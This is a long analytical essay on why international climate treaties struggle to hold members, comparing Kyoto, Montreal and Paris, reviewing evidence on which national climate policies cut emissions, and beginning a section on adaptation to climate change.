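Climate negotiators have worked for thirty years on a problem that AI developers ran into in 2026. Each party wants everybody to hold back, but gains most if only the others do. No world government can force a country to cut its emissions, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must have its own reasons to join and stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of such treaties and found that in both, the treaties often achieve little more than countries would without them.

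### Why members leave

To illustrate, suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would pay 4.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten agree to cut, each receives 10 and pays 4.5, for a net gain of 5.5. But if one country leaves the agreement and the other nine still cut, it receives 9 and pays nothing, which makes it 3.5 better off than if it had stayed. Every other member has the same incentive to leave.

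The treaty can survive with fewer members. In a group of five, each member gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining four would each get 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its 0.5. In a group of six or more, a country can leave and count on the rest to continue, so five is the largest stable group. Its members gain 0.5 each and the five outsiders gain 5 each, so the ten countries together gain 27.5 instead of a possible 55.

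The five countries stay together because members cut emissions more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, points out that members who punish a leaver this way also harm themselves.

Changing the cost of a cut gives a discouraging result.

| Cost of a cut | Largest stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten cut |
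|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

In some economic models, few countries join an international climate agreement when cooperation could achieve a great deal, and nearly all join only when there is little to gain. Economists came to accept this as a general result, although Karp and Simon (2012) observe in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that it rests on particular examples.

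Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, shows how a larger group of countries could hold together. In his model, a treaty limits emissions but not investment in clean technology. If a country stays out, the members expect it back soon, so they sign only a short agreement. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country with plenty of clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts at the next negotiation. The lost investment hurts every country, including the one that stayed out, and this may be enough to make it join.

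A more direct remedy is to penalize countries that leave. In the example, all ten will stay if the penalty is greater than 3.5. The members could impose it by restricting trade with outsiders, but this would also hurt their own exporters. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

The force of a trade restriction also depends on how many countries impose it. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5. With three members, the penalty is 1.5, and other countries stay out. With eight members, it is 4, and the last two countries join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a global problem produces, at best, a coordination game. Countries in such a game join if they expect enough others to join,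 so someone has to get membership past the tipping point.

### Kyoto set binding targets for a few

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Harstad notes that in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, 35 countries committed to cut emissions by an average of 5% from their 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Its Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that required cuts only from rich countries. Canada ratified the treaty, missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia refused to take on targets for the second period. The amendment that set those targets came into force on the period's last day, in December 2020.

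According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a climate treaty has to give countries reasons to join with deep commitments, remain members, and keep their promises. The Kyoto Protocol gave them weak reasons for all three. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by leaving or by negotiating an easier target for that period.

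The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their first targets, some by buying credits from abroad. But several targets were easy. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed with the Soviet economy, years before the treaty took effect. Barrett thought that Kyoto's limits were too generous, and that tighter ones would not have helped unless the treaty also enforced participation and compliance.

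To measure Kyoto's effect on emissions, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared countries with and without targets. Governments that already planned to cut emissions may have been keener to join, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To correct for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a general willingness to sign treaties but shouldn't affect emissions. They estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. Its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making the goods it imports, did not fall, because its people were consuming more goods made elsewhere.

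Two later studies compared countries that had emissions targets with weighted averages of countries that had none, choosing the weights to match the earlier emissions of the countries with targets. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) found very little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions in the major emitters with targets. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, Maamoun (2019) estimated that emissions from the ratifying countries as a group were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty.

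The results evidently depend on how researchers construct the comparison. Even the higher estimate of 7% amounts to less than 2% of global emissions, because countries with targets produced perhaps a quarter of the world's total. If some production moved abroad, the global reduction was smaller.

### Montreal got everyone to join

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was far more successful. It targeted CFCs, chemicals that were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries negotiated the treaty and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

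Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the treaty's success to this threat. A country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Few countries stayed out, so members hardly had to impose the restrictions.

Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. From the early 1990s, richer countries paid into a fund that covered the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. In the worked example, a payment has the same effect as a penalty. A country that would save 3.5 by leaving will stay if it would also lose a payment of 2 and face a penalty of 2.

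Substitutes lowered the costs further. A small number of companies produced most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if the country acted alone, the skin cancers avoided would be worth far more to Americans than the cuts would cost. Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that this comparison of costs and benefits explains much of the difference in how the United States approached the two treaties, since Kyoto looked likely to cost it a lot and bring it little.

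A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol bans. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Cheating was hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas in the air.

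CFCs also trap heat, and Barrett has called the Montreal Protocol the best climate agreement so far. But some of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

Trade restrictions, payments, cheap substitutes and American self-interest all favored the Montreal Protocol, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Few of them apply to carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy, thousands of companies sell them, and the alternatives were expensive when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. In 2008 Barrett proposed breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. Nordhaus instead proposed a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get.

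### Paris let countries choose their own targets

With the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators stopped trying to assign targets. Each country writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years that is supposed to be more ambitious. Governments report on their progress and periodically review whether the pledges are enough to meet the common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries have to submit a pledge, but they face no penalty for breaking it or for leaving the agreement.

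The theory of self-enforcing treaties can explain why nearly every country joined. If each cut in the worked example were a tenth of the size, a country would save 0.35 by leaving instead of 3.5, and some bad publicity might be enough to keep it in. The benefits would also be a tenth as large. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) similarly finds that a treaty can attract a large and growing membership if its members cooperate only partially.

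Supporters of this design hoped that regular review would gradually push countries to do more. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in an experiment and found that review led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett sees enforcement as the main weakness of limits on national emissions, partly because countries may be unwilling to cut without assurance that others will too. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment left out the voters, courts and investors who can put pressure on a real government, but the record since 2015 looks similar to their results.

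According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), only six members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. India is one of the six, but its target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, and the UN Environment Programme projects that its total emissions will rise. Mexico is the only G20 country whose latest plan strengthened its 2030 target.

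### How much warming to expect

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the goals of the Paris Agreement in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*. When governments adopted the agreement, projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C, according to *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The next table gives UNEP's three latest sets of projections. The 2026 projections come from Mail & Guardian and from Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). Unconditional pledges don't depend on foreign help.

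| If governments ... | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Keep their unconditional pledges | 2.8°C | 2.5°C | 2.7°C |
| Keep all their pledges | 2.6°C | 2.3°C | 2.6°C |
| Also reach their net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

The range from 2015 assumed that countries would keep their pledges, so it is best compared with the 2.6 to 2.7°C in the latest report. On that basis, projected warming has fallen by between 0.3 and 0.9°C in eleven years.

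Some of the year-to-year change in projected warming has little to do with what governments did. UNEP attributed a third of the improvement in 2025 to changes in its methods. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that the outlook worsened in 2026 because the United States left the agreement and UNEP revised its figures for past emissions, while the pledges countries had submitted since the previous report made a negligible difference. Climate Action Tracker's own projection of warming under current policies was 2.6°C in its 2025 update and had changed little in four years.

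The US withdrew from the Paris Agreement for the second time on January 27, 2026, having left in 2020 and rejoined the following year. The change in American policy matters more than the lost pledge. Último Segundo reports that the policy change raised projected global emissions by about 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035. Anne Olhoff, lead author on UNEP's 2026 report, expects it to add about 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). Without it, projected warming would have fallen by 0.4 to 1.0°C since 2015, so one country's change of government may have undone between a tenth and a quarter of the improvement. The US government rejects UNEP's analysis, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

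Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, argue that governments sometimes sign treaties because they don't trust themselves or their successors to protect the environment later. In their model, this motive increases treaty membership, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The United States fits that description, but a treaty that a new president can leave within a year does little to constrain later policy.

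UNEP no longer thinks that countries can keep warming from going well past 1.5°C. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030 and by 45% by 2035. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether this is possible.

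### What can the Paris Agreement take credit for?

Emissions have grown more slowly since the agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives an average increase of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate for ten years, they would now be about 9% higher. The agreement may have caused little or none of this difference, because over the same period the pandemic interrupted travel and industry, China's economy slowed, and clean energy became cheap. Its effect could also be larger than the difference if other factors pushed emissions up.

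UNEP claims that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and encouraging renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports. This is difficult to test because almost every country joined the agreement, which leaves no suitable comparison group. With Kyoto, researchers could compare members with countries that had no targets.

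The best evidence for the Paris agreement is its effect on national law. Its goals have no penalty attached, but in Britain and Germany they became domestic obligations that courts could examine. At the Paris conference, governments asked the UN's climate science panel to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the panel published its findings in 2018. In 2019, Britain's official climate advisers relied on these findings and the Paris goals when they recommended a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, which Parliament made law within weeks. Germany's climate law referred to the Paris temperature goal. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the law left too much of the burden to people after 2030, and the government responded by moving its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045.

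A shared long-term goal can also affect investment. A company deciding whether to build a steel plant that will run for forty years has to guess what emissions governments will allow in 2050, and similar targets in dozens of countries make strict limits more likely. But governments can adopt a target without the policies to meet it, and whether those policies have cut emissions is a separate question.

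### Small groups or global targets?

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and David Victor, a political scientist, doubt that global targets account for most cuts in emissions. Soon after the Paris conference, they proposed a new way of coordinating climate policy in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016), and they developed the case in a 2022 book, *Fixing the Climate*. They argue that diplomats could not write sensible targets for steel and aviation because nobody knew in advance how to make steel or fly aircraft without emissions. Agreements that need everyone's consent also tend to be as weak as the least willing country wants.

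Sabel and Victor propose that small groups of willing governments and companies work on one industry at a time. The groups would try different technologies, compare results often and drop what failed. Companies that refused to take part would risk losing access to markets. In their view, this is how the Montreal Protocol really worked. Panels that included industry engineers examined the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals one by one, and members allowed temporary exemptions where no substitute existed, such as in asthma inhalers. Companies had a reason to cooperate because the alternative was a ban.

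Such groups could matter more than their size suggests, because a few countries can fund research that makes cutting emissions worthwhile for all. In the worked example, suppose five of the ten countries each spend 5 on research, which lowers the cost of a cut from 4.5 to 0.9. Every country then gains from cutting even if it acts alone, so all ten cut without a treaty or a penalty. Each gains 9.1 from the cuts, which leaves the five that paid for the research with 4.1 each, compared with 0.5 in the stable group. Countries would still prefer that somebody else paid for the research.

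Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the market, and the price of panels had fallen steeply by the time the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015. Since then, solar capacity has grown seven times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios anticipated, according to the Mail & Guardian. The agreement may have increased demand, but it can't have caused the earlier fall in price.

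Sabel and Victor's argument is strongest on technology, and the British and German cases are the best reply to it. Small groups can make clean steel cheaper, but they don't give a court or a parliament a date by which the whole economy has to stop emitting. The two approaches are also compatible, since the Paris Agreement leaves countries free to form such groups. The agreement probably accounts for some of the fall in projected warming, but far from all of it, and nobody has a good way to estimate its share more precisely.

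Governments have at least kept using the Paris process since the American withdrawal. All G20 members except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States have submitted new plans with targets for 2035. In Barrett's theory, the remaining members cut their emissions less when a country leaves. That hasn't visibly happened, though they had promised so little that they had few commitments to weaken.

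## Which national climate policies have cut emissions?

The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own policies, and governments have adopted thousands, from fuel taxes to bans on oil heating. Most researchers pick a prominent policy, such as a carbon tax in a rich country, and estimate its effect on emissions. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues instead looked for large falls in emissions first, then examined what governments had been doing at the time.

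### Searching for sudden falls

The list of policies came from an OECD database, which records about 1,500 times a government adopted or tightened a climate policy between 1998 and 2022. The database covers buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, which produced 81% of global emissions in 2019.

For each sector, a statistical model predicted a country's CO2 emissions from its population, the size of its economy, its weather and its own long-run trend. Other countries served as a control group, with rich and developing countries kept separate. An algorithm then searched for years in which a country's emissions dropped well below the prediction and stayed there. The researchers gave the algorithm no information about where or when any policy had started, so they could not favour the policies they expected to work.

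Suppose transport emissions in ten similar countries grow by 1% a year. In one country they drop by 15% in 2010, then resume growing by 1% a year. Its economy and weather are ordinary in 2010, so the algorithm marks that year as a break. Stechemesser and colleagues then check the database for any policy within two years of the break. If the government raised its fuel tax in 2009, they match the break to the tax.

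The study found 69 breaks: 24 in buildings, 19 in transport, 16 in industry and 10 in electricity. It matched 63 of these to at least one policy. The average break lowered a sector's emissions by 19%, with the largest falls in electricity (26%) and the smallest in transport (13%). Together, the successful interventions cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. The upper figure is only about 3% of annual global greenhouse gas emissions.

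### Why 63 out of 1,500 is not a success rate

An intervention can consist of several policies, and 70% of the matched breaks involved two or more, so dividing the 63 successful interventions by the 1,500 policies, which gives about 4%, doesn't show that 96% of climate policies fail. If every successful intervention had combined three policies, the 63 would account for 189 policies, or about 13% of the total.

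The method also misses many policies that work. It can detect only falls in emissions above a minimum that ranges from 4.5% to 13%, so it would miss a tax that cut a sector's emissions by 3%. Gradual effects are also hard to detect. A building code applies mainly to new buildings, so it lowers emissions a little each year as they replace old ones, and the model may treat that slow decline as part of the country's normal trend. The model also controls for policies that apply across the whole European Union, so it largely misses their effects.

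Matching policies to breaks by date could also link a policy to a break it did not cause. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly, each sector of each country would have about nine over 25 years, and a date picked at random would have roughly a five-in-six chance of falling within two years of one. Real policies come in clusters, which lowers the chance, but closeness in time is still weak evidence that a particular policy caused a particular break. Stronger evidence comes from the size of the breaks compared with the control countries, and from other researchers who have found effects from some of the same policies by other methods.

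### Mixes, prices and national income

Most kinds of policy cut emissions more in combination than alone. Drops in buildings-sector emissions that involved a ban or phase-out of fossil-fuel heating averaged 32% when the ban was part of a mix and 13% when it stood alone. One reason is that a ban on new oil boilers doesn't affect the boilers people already have. Another is that people with more efficient homes may heat them more. A higher fuel price counters both problems, and most of the effective mixes included a tax or a cut in fossil-fuel subsidies.

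Taxation was the only kind of policy that worked about as well alone as in a mix, or better, in every sector. This category includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. Pricing worked especially well in industry, where companies have a direct interest in cutting costs. In rich countries, 43% of the successful interventions in industry relied on pricing alone.

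These averages cover only the breaks, so a policy that failed nine times and cut emissions sharply once would look very effective. The comparison shows how large a success can be but doesn't measure how likely success is. Stechemesser and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the typical effect of a policy.

In developing countries, by contrast, no pricing intervention in electricity succeeded, although pricing made up about 13% of the policies adopted or tightened there. The OECD attributes this partly to prices that were too low. Many developing countries also lack competitive electricity markets. If officials decide which power stations run and what customers pay, a tax on coal may not change anyone's behaviour. The successes in that sector came from subsidies and regulation, but the percentages imply that there were only about three.

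Stechemesser and colleagues suggest that the order of policies may matter. A government can first use subsidies and regulation to make clean technology cheaper and create companies with an interest in selling it, then introduce a carbon price against weaker opposition.

### Britain's power stations

The algorithm found two breaks in Britain's electricity sector, in 2015 and 2016. Earlier researchers had mostly credited the carbon price floor, a minimum price on power stations' emissions that Britain introduced in 2013. Power companies already had to buy permits under the EU's trading system, but permits were cheap, so the government added its own tax. By 2015 the tax had reached about £18 per tonne.

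A coal-fired power station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and an efficient gas-fired one about 0.4. The tax therefore added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. That £9 difference was often enough to make gas the cheaper fuel. Companies ran their gas plants more and their coal plants less, and then began to close the coal plants.

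Several other policies also encouraged lower emissions. Electricity suppliers had to buy a share of their power from renewable sources, and the government guaranteed prices for small renewable producers and held auctions for large ones. Air pollution standards became stricter. In late 2015 ministers announced that they would phase out coal power, which gave owners little reason to spend money on old plants.

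Economists disagree about how much the tax alone cut emissions. Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compared Britain with a weighted average of other European countries and estimated that the tax cut the sector's emissions by 20 to 26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2022), in *How effective is carbon pricing?*, put the cut at 6% between 2013 and 2016. Part of the gap arises because Abrell and colleagues looked at how existing plants changed their output from hour to hour, while Leroutier's comparison also captures plants that closed.

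Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired plant shut in September 2024. Unlike many countries, Britain already had enough gas plants to replace much of the coal. Britain's carbon tax would have achieved less in a country that first had to build gas plants.

### Carbon prices elsewhere

Governments had introduced more than 70 carbon pricing schemes by 2024. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 evaluations of 21 of these schemes. Each evaluation compared actual emissions with an estimate of what emissions would have been without the carbon price.

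At least 17 of the schemes produced immediate and substantial emissions cuts of 5% to 21%. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so published estimates are probably too high on average. After correcting for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues put the range at 4% to 15%. Most schemes still have no rigorous evaluation, and the ones that do may not be typical. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt pointed out in *Carbon pricing works, major meta-study finds* (2024) that the research did not yet cover the recent rise in carbon prices. An EU permit cost about €25 in 2020 and more than €80 two years later, so the older results may understate how much a high price can cut emissions.

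An earlier review, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (Green, 2021), examined 37 studies and found that carbon prices generally reduced emissions by between 0 and 2% a year. These figures look lower than the later range largely because they are annual. A cut of 1% a year for a decade would leave emissions almost 10% lower, which is well inside that range. Green's figures do show why a carbon price at the levels most governments have chosen cannot bring emissions near zero by itself.

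UNEP published a broader review in October 2026, drawing on more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. According to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026), electricity policies made emissions an average of 9% lower than they would otherwise have been. Carbon taxes, emissions trading and other economic measures cut them by 5 to 13%. UNEP cautioned that the evidence comes from particular countries and periods. But three reviews, using different methods and partly different evidence, all found that carbon prices have cut emissions by a moderate amount so far.

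### How solar power became cheap

An evaluation of one country's emissions can miss a policy's most important effect, which may be to make a technology cheaper for everyone else. Solar power is the best example. According to Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4 cents in 2024.

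The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Manufacturers learned to waste less silicon, made more efficient cells and built larger factories. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of where it started (0.8¹⁰). The first buyers pay the most, but the benefit goes to later buyers all over the world. Few private customers would pay extra to make panels cheaper for others, so the early market depended heavily on governments.

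Space agencies were the first major buyers of solar panels, because weight matters more than price on a satellite. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government bought panels in successive batches and demanded better performance each time. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. A German law from 2000 guaranteed producers of solar electricity about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than ten times the wholesale price. Installations built in later years were guaranteed less, which put pressure on manufacturers to cut costs. Chinese companies, with cheap loans and support from local governments, then built factories on a scale that Germany and Japan had not attempted.

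Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Their effect is hard to measure because lower prices also increase sales. Early purchases don't always lower costs. Nuclear power stations in the United States and France became more expensive as companies built more of them. Solar panels are small, identical and easy to mass-produce, which gives manufacturers far more chances to learn.

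German consumers paid for much of this through a surcharge on their electricity. At its peak in 2017, the surcharge was almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The policy was expensive relative to the German emissions it prevented. The cheap panels that India, Brazil and Pakistan now install make its value look much greater, though nobody can say exactly how much of the price fall Germany caused.

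### The pragmatist case

Years earlier, *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010) had argued that climate policy should concentrate on making clean energy cheap. It appeared a few months after the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding treaty, and it argued that the treaty approach had achieved no discernible cut in emissions in 15 years. It recommended that governments stop treating emissions as the single goal of policy and pursue aims that people already support, such as energy for the poor, cleaner air and protection against extreme weather, in ways that also reduce emissions. A carbon tax that started low and rose slowly would pay for research until clean energy was cheaper than fossil fuels.

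Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and one of the paper's authors, gave the political reasoning in *The Climate Fix* (2010). His "iron law" of climate policy holds that when emission targets conflict with economic growth, growth takes priority every time. He thinks people will pay something to protect the climate, but not much.

Pielke reasoned from an identity in which emissions equal population multiplied by income per person, energy used per unit of income, and carbon released per unit of energy. If no government will deliberately shrink its population or economy, governments can cut emissions only through the last two factors, which both depend mainly on technology. For example, if the economy grows by 3% a year and emissions have to fall by 2% a year, emissions per unit of income must fall by about 5% a year. Pielke concluded that governments will miss any target that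 requires a much faster rate of decline than any country has managed.

The history of solar power supports part of this argument. Cheap panels spread in countries with weak climate policies because people wanted cheap electricity. But the panels became cheap partly because Germany spent heavily on the technology when it was far from competitive. It isn't obvious that the modest tax and research programme in *The Hartwell Paper* would have provided as much support.

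### Which policies last?

The iron law makes a prediction, which is that governments will abandon policies that noticeably hurt the economy. The record is mixed.

| Policy | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's carbon tax, 1991 | Drivers and households, with lower rates for industry | Still in force, at more than €100 per tonne |
| EU emissions trading, 2005 | Power companies and factories | Survived years of very low prices, then reforms raised them |
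| Australia's carbon price, 2012 | Large emitters, which passed much of the cost on | Parliament repealed it in 2014 |
| France's planned fuel tax rise, 2019 | Drivers | The government cancelled it after the "yellow vest" protests |
| Canada's fuel charge, 2019 | Drivers and households, who received rebates | The government ended it in 2025 but kept carbon pricing for industry |
| US clean energy subsidies, 2022 | Taxpayers | Congress cut them back sharply in 2025 |
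| Washington State's emissions cap, 2023 | Fuel suppliers and other large emitters | 62% of voters rejected a repeal in 2024 |

Australia, France and Canada fit the iron law best, but a conflict with economic growth doesn't explain these cases well. Australia's economy kept growing while it had a carbon price, and most Canadian households received more in rebates than they paid directly in carbon charges. People saw the costs at the petrol pump or on their bills but could easily overlook the benefits, and opposition politicians campaigned against the policies for years. A more accurate rule would be that visible costs to households are politically dangerous, whether or not they measurably harm the economy.

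Sweden shows that even these costs can be acceptable. Its government introduced the carbon tax at a much lower rate than today's, cut income taxes in the same reform, and raised the carbon tax over three decades. *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2019) estimated that the carbon tax and the addition of value-added tax to fuel prices cut Sweden's transport emissions by almost 11%, with the carbon tax responsible for the larger share. A defender of the iron law could reply that the carbon tax survived because it never seriously conflicted with growth, but if the same is said of every policy that survives, no evidence could refute the law.

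The American case is a problem for the pragmatists. The 2022 subsidies were meant to avoid the political risks of a carbon tax by offering people benefits instead of imposing costs. Much of the new investment went to districts represented by Republicans, who were expected to defend the subsidies, but most of those representatives voted to cut them. Subsidies also cost the government money, so a new majority can cut them to help pay for lower taxes.

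Some results outlast the policies that produced them. A government can end a solar subsidy, but panels will not go back to their 1976 price. If a future British government abolished every climate law, Britain would still have to build new coal-fired power stations before it could return to coal. The effect of a carbon price is easier to undo if it changes only how often existing plants run, because companies can reverse that decision once the price ends. When Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, its power companies still had coal plants they could use.

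### Far above the goals

The case against relying on gradual measures is that emissions are still very high after thirty years of them. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to Carbon Brief. That was about the same as in 2024, and the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the total rose or fell. Even if governments carried out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above UNEP's most ambitious path for returning warming to 1.5°C and 6 billion above its path for staying below 2°C, according to UNEP figures in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

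Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Part of the fall is probably a temporary result of the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total CO2 emissions are still expected to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of deforestation and fires. The paper also finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuels still supply the other third, and emissions from them cannot fall for long until clean energy grows by more than energy demand does.

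Total CO2 emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. The world economy has grown at about 3% a year, so by Pielke's identity, emissions per unit of output have been falling by about 2.6% a year. On UNEP's ambitious path, greenhouse gases fall by 45% by 2035, or almost 6% a year. If the economy kept growing at 3%, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by about 8.5% a year, more than three times as fast as they have been.

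Copying the best existing policies wouldn't be enough to meet the Paris goals. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries achieved one average-sized success in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26% of the gap between those goals and the emissions then expected for that year. If every country matched the largest success found in each sector, they would close 41%.

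Delay is especially harmful because CO2 accumulates. Warming depends on the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, so emissions add to it every year even when their growth slows. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Waiting for cheap technology therefore leads to more warming, even if the technology eventually arrives.

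Pragmatists can answer that governments did not choose gradual measures over a stricter policy that would have worked, because they also announced strict targets and missed many of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks tougher targets would have been enough, but a weaker defense of the gradual measures themselves, because governments could have done more of what worked. Britain's tax, Germany's solar law and Sweden's fuel prices were politically possible in those countries, and most large emitters tried nothing as strong.

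Progress also varies too much between countries for a single political rule to explain it. China's emissions are projected to fall by 0.9% in 2026, while India's are projected to rise by 4.4%. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, largely because its government treated clean technology as a source of growth. In the United States, greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than in any other country, as electricity demand grew and power companies burned more coal, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). They are projected to fall again in 2026, mainly because power companies are burning less coal.

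## What has adaptation to climate change achieved, and where does it stop?

The world will keep warming for decades even if governments start cutting emissions much faster. How much harm this does depends partly on adaptation, which ranges from expensive projects like sea walls to simple measures like phoning elderly people during a heatwave. Much of it protects people from weather that would be dangerous even without climate change.

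### Are weather disasters killing fewer people?

Weather disasters kill a much smaller share of the people exposed to them than they did in the 1980s. In *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, Formetta and Feyen (2019) analysed the insurance company Munich Re's records of 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves and other events, which together killed about 815,000 people between 1980 and 2016. For each event, they used population maps to count the people within a circle around the centre of the damage, then divided the deaths by that number to get a death rate. Munich Re doesn't record the exact area each disaster affected, so they tried radii from 50 to 400 kilometres. The death rate fell over time with all of them.

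From 1980–1989 to 2007–2016, the average death rate fell by a factor of about 6.5, and economic losses as a share of output in the affected areas fell by a factor of nearly five. Poorer countries improved faster, but their death rate was still 4.4 times that of richer countries, and about nine times as high for coastal floods and windstorms.

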